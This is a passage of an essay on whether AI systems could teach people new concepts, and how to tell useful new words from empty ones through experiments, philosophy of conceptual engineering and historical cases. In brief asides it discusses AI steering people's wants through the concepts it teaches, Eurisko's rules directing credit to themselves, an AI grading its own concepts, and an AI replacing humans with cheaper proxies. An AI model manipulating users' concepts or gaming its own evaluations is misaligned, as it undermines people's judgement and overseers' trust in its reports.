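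This is probably the best reply for most practical problems. In one of Conitzer's stories, humans may only give ants information. They tell the ants where food and predators are, but cannot explain infectious disease. Humans are far better students than ants. They can learn a placeholder word and work out its meaning later, write things down, and build on what earlier generations learned. Chess grandmasters seem to have learned at least something from AlphaZero after seeing only a few examples.

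Still, people may never be able to grasp some concepts. The philosopher Colin McGinn argued in 1989 that a mind is *cognitively closed* to something if its ways of forming concepts can never lead it to grasp that thing. Monkeys cannot form the concept of an electron, and McGinn thinks people cannot form the concept that would explain how the brain produces consciousness. We can observe our experience only by introspection and the brain only through our senses, and he thinks neither method can give us an idea of what connects them.

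Daniel Dennett objected that monkeys do not understand questions about electrons, whereas people do understand questions about consciousness. But this does not show that people could understand the answer, because a question and its answer can need different concepts, as in Bromberger's b-predicament. Rule and Piantadosi's theory is a bigger challenge to McGinn. If people already have the parts of every possible concept, no concept is closed to them in principle. But a concept with a billion parts would still be too long for anybody to learn, so someone who has to make a decision this year could not use it even if it is not closed to them in principle.

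Teaching also gives the teacher a lot of influence. An AI that chose which concepts people learned, and in what order, could steer what they later asked for, even if it never refused a request.

### Concepts that different minds share

How much an AI would have to teach people depends on whether the natural abstraction hypothesis is true. Wentworth and Lorell (2024), in *… Wait, our models of semantics should inform fluid mechanics?!?*, discuss a strong version of it, suggesting that all human concepts belong to a few types, which people express with nouns, verbs, adjectives and short phrases such as "dog fur". These types might also cover every kind of concept that is natural in our world. An eddy in a river, for example, has a shape and a path, much like a solid object. If they do, people would sometimes lack a particular concept, but they could always make a word for it without needing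 a new kind of language.

One argument for this is that evolution should have equipped people with every type of concept that is useful for understanding the world. People have also worked hard to find words for their ideas, so they have probably found a way to express every basic type. But Wentworth and Lorell admit that some types of concept could be alien to human minds, or could be ones people use but can't put into words. They add that new types could become natural if the world changes enough, for example because AI takes over. This is a large exception, because the formulation argument is meant to apply to a world that AI has transformed.

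A concept of a familiar type can also be too awkward to use. One commenter on the post imagines a language in which every noun and adjective must show how long it will probably remain accurate. A redwood that a farmer plans to cut down would be a "33-year-redwood". This would help with long-term planning, but the commenter doubts the language would ever catch on.

If the strong version is right, step 2 is true only until people extend their vocabulary, and a capable adviser could help them do that. The more familiar version is less helpful because it implies only that an AI will share many of our concepts, and so know what we mean by "tree" or "person". The formulation argument already assumes that the adviser understands us perfectly. An AI could have all our concepts and also many others that we cannot learn.

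Things are much worse if even the familiar version is false. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Wentworth writes that he would then expect an AI to be unable to follow instructions reliably, because the meanings of our words would not translate faithfully into its own terms. If it wanted to keep humans around, it might replace us with something that took fewer resources and fitted its own idea of a human. Researchers who looked inside it would find only rough clues. Wentworth says a 99% chance of doom would be reasonable in such a world, but he thinks there is only about a 10–20% chance that we live in it.

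Language models already discuss human concepts fluently, so the most extreme failure looks unlikely. Representing what people care about is very useful for predicting what they say and do. But a model that represents these concepts won't necessarily use them when it pursues its own goals.

The overlap may also depend on the kind of concept. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* predicts that advanced AI will keep fairly human concepts of things we can see, such as dogs and tables, but will invent its own in physics, mathematics and specialised fields. In a comment on Wentworth's post, Yudkowsky expects some overlap even on electrons. He is more worried about concepts that depend on the thinker's own mind, such as "easy to understand". An AI that has nothing like effort may lack this concept, and he thinks human values depend heavily on concepts like it. If so, people and AI could agree much more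 easily on whether someone is alive than on whether that person's life is going well.

### What people can still rule out

People can often say what they don't want even when they cannot say what they do want. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of AI. He could not specify a good one, but he would not want it to cover the solar system with paperclips, even though he does not know what a paperclip or a solar system is. To rule this out, he would only need to say that the AI must not kill his family.

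Yudkowsky thinks the wishes of our distant future selves should count for more when they are objections. Suppose there is an 80% chance that those future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we cannot understand. He doesn't think this would justify filling people's lives with cheesecake, but he thinks it would probably justify stopping anyone from destroying the cheesecakes we have.

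Rules like these can have serious drawbacks. In one of Conitzer's stories, humans may take only actions that ants can recognise. They lead infected ants away from the colony but may not use an antifungal drug, and many colonies collapse. In another, the ant hill is sacred and nobody may alter it. Humans spread through the galaxy to protect the ants, which stay on Earth and never find out whether they would have liked to live elsewhere.

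The wording of a rule also matters. In a third story, humans get their satisfaction from spearing anteaters, so they breed huge numbers of them and release them next to ant colonies. If ants could make rules, they could not have prohibited an anteater farm, because they have no concept of one, but they could have prohibited anything that gets more ants eaten. People can likewise prohibit deaths, hunger and pain without knowing how an AI might cause them. Such a rule would not stop a harm that fits no human concept, or help people ask for a benefit they cannot yet imagine.

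## How can people tell a useful new word from an empty one?

If AI systems teach people new concepts, they will probably use new words, and some of those will be useless. A word can sound profound without helping anyone think, but a useful one can also look pointless at first. In 1545 the Italian mathematician Girolamo Cardano noticed that $5+\sqrt{-15}$ and $5-\sqrt{-15}$ add up to 10 and multiply to 40. He called this result refined but useless. Physicists now use such numbers in the basic equation of quantum mechanics.

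### The verifier gap

Cao and Yang call this difficulty the *verifier gap*. Part of a new primitive's value lies in tasks that nobody can state until the primitive is in use. If $\pi$ is the primitive, we can split its value into two parts:

$$V(\pi) = V_{\text{old}}(\pi) + V_{\text{new}}(\pi).$$

$V_{\text{old}}$ is how much $\pi$ helps with tasks people can already state, and $V_{\text{new}}$ is how much it helps with tasks people can state only later. Anyone who judges $\pi$ in advance can estimate only $V_{\text{old}}$.

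Slow or expensive testing is a separate problem from not knowing what to test for. A drug trial may take years, but the researchers can write down before it starts what would count as success. Nobody in 1545 could have written down "helps to describe the state of an electron" as a test for Cardano's numbers. A good way to tell the two problems apart is to ask whether people could describe the test today, even if they had to wait years for the result.

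The gap is often smaller than it sounds, because many good concepts also help with an old problem. The equation $x^3 = 15x+4$ has the solution 4, but the standard formula gives

$$\sqrt[3]{2+\sqrt{-121}}+\sqrt[3]{2-\sqrt{-121}}.$$

In 1572 Rafael Bombelli showed that these cube roots are $2+\sqrt{-1}$ and $2-\sqrt{-1}$, which add up to 4. Similarly, Black's distinction between heat and temperature explained Boerhaave's mercury measurements and led to new questions.

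When the real test isn't available, Cao and Yang suggest easier ones, such as whether a concept shortens the description of existing data or helps to predict new data. They also suggest keeping some apparently useless concepts for a while, much as many scientists are free to follow their curiosity. But a system can learn to pass the easier tests without doing anything useful. Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko, from the early 1980s, could revise its own rules for deciding what was worth pursuing, and some rules ended up directing credit to themselves.

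Lenat's program AM seemed to be very good at inventing mathematical concepts. It worked by changing small programs, and Lenat later concluded that much of its success came from the programming language, in which random changes often produced something mathematically meaningful. Cao and Yang therefore don't trust an observer's impression that something new has emerged. They would remove the concept and see whether the system does worse.

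That is a much better test, but it only works once a concept is in use, and it can favour an established mistake. A chemist in 1770 who lost the concept of phlogiston could have explained less about burning. It would have been more informative to compare phlogiston with oxygen than with no concept at all.

### Making words on purpose

In *The possible shared Craft of deliberate Lexicogenesis*, Benson-Tilsen (2023) argues that people should get better at making words deliberately and help each other do it. People who work on something new often have thoughts that their existing words distort, and a good word lets them return to a thought later and build on it. He compares this to programming, where naming a piece of code lets people reuse it without going through every line again.

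He also points out that we may overestimate how adequate our vocabulary is, because the ideas we have words for are the easiest to think of. This is a good reason to suspect that some ideas get lost, but it doesn't show how many or how valuable they are. He accepts that in much of science, experiments matter far more than names.

His advice on when to make a word comes down to three questions:

- Is there something new that people want to say?
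- Does an existing word already do the job, perhaps in another field or language?
- Would a short phrase be enough?

One failure Benson-Tilsen reports is his own system of names for 1,001 powers of ten, with exponents from −50 to 50 in steps of 0.1. Five billion was "sproyp" and two thousand was "plohg". He never found himself using the names, which is unsurprising, since "five billion" is already a short phrase.

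Another of his suggestions, "codiverge", does better. Suppose Alice wants to spend 5 million on schools and 5 million on roads. Bob prefers 8 and 4, and Carol prefers 7 and 7. Bob and Carol disagree with each other, but they have both moved away from Alice in a somewhat similar direction. In general, views $X$ and $Y$ codiverge from $Z$ if

$$(X-Z)\cdot(Y-Z) > 0.$$

Here the result is $3\times2 + (-1)\times2 = 4$, so Bob and Carol codiverge from Alice. They could just say "We both want more for schools", so the word would be more useful in an argument where they can't yet name what they have in common.

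These questions are better at catching redundant words than false ones. "Phlogiston" would have passed all three, because it let chemists say something new that no existing word or short phrase expressed. Benson-Tilsen therefore adds other criteria. For example, a word should mark a real division in the world, and it should not assume much more than people know. "Vitamin" breaks the second of these rules, because it implies that vitamins are amines, and most are not. Whewell's "anode" is safer because it refers only to a position.

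His questions also suit lexical gaps better than conceptual ones. A person who lacks the concept may be unable to say what new sentence they want. They might have to use a placeholder word for some time before they can answer even the first question.

### Changing the subject

Philosophers call a closely related activity *conceptual engineering*. In *What is Conceptual Engineering and What Should It Be?*, Chalmers (2020) defines it as designing, implementing and evaluating concepts. Implementing a concept means using it and perhaps getting other people to use it. Herman Cappelen concentrates on repairing defective concepts, but Chalmers thinks building new ones is at least as important.

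Chalmers evaluates concepts much as Benson-Tilsen evaluates words. He thinks a concept matters, at least in philosophy that aims at truth, because of the claims people can make with it. That is also why the verifier gap is a problem for philosophers, who cannot count claims that nobody can make yet.

Unlike Benson-Tilsen, many conceptual engineers want to change what existing words mean. In *How Not to Change the Subject*, Haslanger (2020) gives the example of "race". If the word applies only to groups that meet certain biological conditions, people may miss important truths about how society treats those groups. Changing its meaning could let them state these truths.

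The standard objection to replacing a concept is that it changes the subject. In 1950 the philosopher Rudolf Carnap described replacing everyday concepts with more exact ones, using "fish" as an example. Zoologists had adopted a narrower concept that excludes whales because it supports more generalizations about the animals it covers. P. F. Strawson replied in 1963 that such a replacement does not solve a philosophical problem about the original concept. The general objection, as Sundell puts it in *Changing the Subject* (2020), is that if someone asks about one kind of thing and you answer about another, you haven't answered the question.

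This mattered in an 1818 trial in New York, where a jury had to decide whether a law on the inspection of "fish oil" covered whale oil. The naturalist Samuel Mitchill testified that whales are not fish. His concept was better for zoology, but the legislators had not necessarily been using it, and the jury found that the law covered whale oil.

A new word largely avoids the objection that it changes the subject, because the person who introduces it can admit to doing so. But Chalmers points out that old words can have legal and social roles that new ones lack. For example, calling a same-sex couple's relationship a "civil union" does not give it everything that comes with "marriage".

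Koch (2021), in *Why Conceptual Engineers Should Not Worry About Topics*, argues that philosophers should stop asking whether a revised concept keeps the same topic, and ask instead whether the change is justified and whether to keep the old word for it. *The Old Problem Problem* argues that Strawson's objection still has no fully satisfactory answer. Koch seems right about how to evaluate a concept, but when someone has replaced the original question, the people who asked it should still be told, like the oil merchant in New York who needed to know whether he owed a fee.

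### Concepts from a chatbot

One writer asked ChatGPT-4 to invent a useful new concept comparable to "human rights" or "technology". One suggestion was "internal networking", which means deepening relationships with family, friends, colleagues and local contacts instead of seeking new ones.

The term "internal networking" does badly on Benson-Tilsen's questions. People can already say "keeping up with the people you know", which is short and clearer, and it is hard to think of a sentence that needs the new term. The term could also mislead people, since it sounds like getting to know people within your own company.

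ChatGPT-4 also suggested "thought ecology", an approach to well-being that seeks an "ecological" balance among a person's thoughts, beliefs, attitudes and feelings. The name is not very original, since Gregory Bateson published *Steps to an Ecology of Mind* in 1972. The term does at least suggest a new sentence, "Her thought ecology is out of balance", but the definition gives no way to tell whether this is true.

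That might not make "thought ecology" useless. "Temperature" also started as a word for a mixture or balance, and it became far more useful after people had thermometers. But nobody has proposed a similar instrument for measuring thoughts, so for now "thought ecology" is a metaphor that might one day become a concept. The writer who asked for the concepts also found them interesting but not very new.

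Benson-Tilsen got a better word from ChatGPT by supplying the idea himself. He wanted a word that is to "valley" as "foothill" is to "mountain", and after a little prodding ChatGPT suggested "rimdale". You can more or less work out the meaning from the parts, and a geographer might well use it. But "side valley" may be close enough, and he already had the concept and lacked only a word.

These examples came from a model far less capable than current ones, so they are weak evidence of what AI can do now. But they show how easily a model can produce a name and a plausible definition, which is why people need better tests than whether a concept sounds interesting.

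### Checks that people could run

A simple experiment could test whether a new word helps. Researchers would randomly divide people into three groups. One would learn the word with its definition and some examples, another would get only the definition and examples, and the third would get none of these. Everyone would then work on the same new cases. This approach has some support among philosophers. In *Fully experimental conceptual engineering*, Andow (2020) argues that a successful conceptual engineering project could consist entirely of experiments.

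| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The word and the paraphrase help equally | The concept is useful but doesn't need a word |
| The word helps more than the paraphrase | The word itself is useful |
| The paraphrase helps more than the word | The word is misleading |
| Neither helps | The concept is empty, badly taught or already familiar |

Researchers could start by checking whether people who know the word sort new cases alike. They would have to allow for agreement by chance. Suppose two people each say that 70% of cases fit the concept, and they agree on 80% of cases. If they were answering independently, they would still agree on $0.7^2+0.3^2=58\%$. A standard measure of agreement beyond chance, Cohen's kappa, is therefore

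$$\frac{0.80-0.58}{1-0.58}\approx 0.52,$$

where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 no better than chance.

Agreement doesn't show that a concept is any good. *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (Guilbeault, Srinivasa Desikan and Evans, 2026) describes experiments in which large groups invented categories from scratch. Separate groups arrived at similar categories, even though individuals varied a lot. Weak shared biases seem to be enough to cause this, so they might also explain why people sort cases alike. Victorian doctors could presumably have agreed on which streets smelled worst, but in south London a household's water source was a much better guide to cholera.

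A stronger check is whether the word helps people predict something they can observe independently. To test "thought ecology", researchers could show people interviews and ask them to predict which interviewees will be depressed six months later. If people who had learned the term did no better than people who had only read that thoughts and feelings affect each other, the term would be unnecessary. Retesting both groups after a month would also be worthwhile, because a word's main advantage may be that it helps people remember the concept.

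Finally, researchers could ask people in each group to write down questions they want answered. The researchers would then replace the new word with its paraphrase, so that judges could not tell the groups apart, and the judges would look for questions that only the people with the word had asked. This check comes closest to dealing with the verifier gap, because the researchers do not have to think of the questions themselves. But new questions can be bad ones, such as how much phlogiston charcoal contains. To find out whether they are, somebody would have to try to answer them, which might take years.

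If people keep using a word, that is also evidence that it is useful. Maradan's *Uncertainty in deliberate lexical interventions* uses collections of Esperanto texts to explore why speakers accept or reject words. Studying use in this way could reveal problems that a short experiment would miss. However, people may also adopt a word because it is fashionable or comes from someone they admire, as Faraday found when he mentioned Whewell's name to critics of his new terms.

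### Who supplies the words

A new word can also change what people notice and want. According to Haslanger, concepts organise people's attention, memory and feelings, so sharing a concept involves more than sorting things the same way. For example, to understand how people use "pink" in some settings, you have to know that they associate it with femininity. Someone who learns a word from others may pick up such associations without examining them.

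Suppose an AI tells a fairly contented person that their thought ecology is out of balance. They might start watching their thoughts for signs of imbalance, find some, and want to fix a problem they had never noticed. They would probably feel much the same whether the AI had helped them recognise a real difficulty, as the discussion group did for Wendy Sanford, or had created a worry about nothing.

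Words for AI itself raise the same issue. In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) argue that the way people describe AI systems affects how they understand these systems and what roles they allow them. They propose the term "linguistic pareidolia" for perceiving a human-like mind behind text that resembles what people write. Pareidolia is seeing faces in things such as clouds. They say that perceiving a mind in this way isn't necessarily mistaken. But there is never really a face in the cloud, so the name suggests that the perception is mistaken, while their definition leaves that open.

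An AI that talks to millions of people every day might have enough power to change how they use an established word. Cappelen argues that nobody has much control over what words mean, partly because meanings depend on past events that nobody can change. If so, an AI company could not simply decide what a word means. But Chalmers replies that for most practical purposes it is enough to change how people use a word. He finds even this very hard, and says that changing an established word takes great power, luck or a small community.

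This influence could also be hard to see from outside. Guilbeault and colleagues point out that researchers use AI models to study culture while the same kind of model is changing it. If an AI introduced a word and people began to use it, the word would appear in the training text of later models, which might treat it as an ordinary part of the language.

The best reply to this worry is that people can compare vocabularies and drop the words that don't help. Chalmers recommends keeping several concepts for different purposes, so people can adopt a new one without giving up the old one. Benson-Tilsen says each word "has to prove itself to speakers", and hopes newcomers to a field will feel free not to pretend they understand its jargon. Both suggestions would make it easier to reject a word later.

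To tell a useful new word from an empty one, people need real alternatives and a way to judge the word that doesn't depend on whoever supplied it. If one AI introduced a concept, designed the test and marked the answers, it could repeat Eurisko's mistake on a much larger scale. Instead, different groups could develop rival terms, and researchers could test them against outcomes people can describe without using any of those terms, such as whether patients recover.

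Dropping a bad word can take a long time, as it did with "oxygenated muriatic acid". Chemists could at least test that name in a laboratory. A word that changes what people want would be harder to test, because it might already have influenced what the people judging it want.
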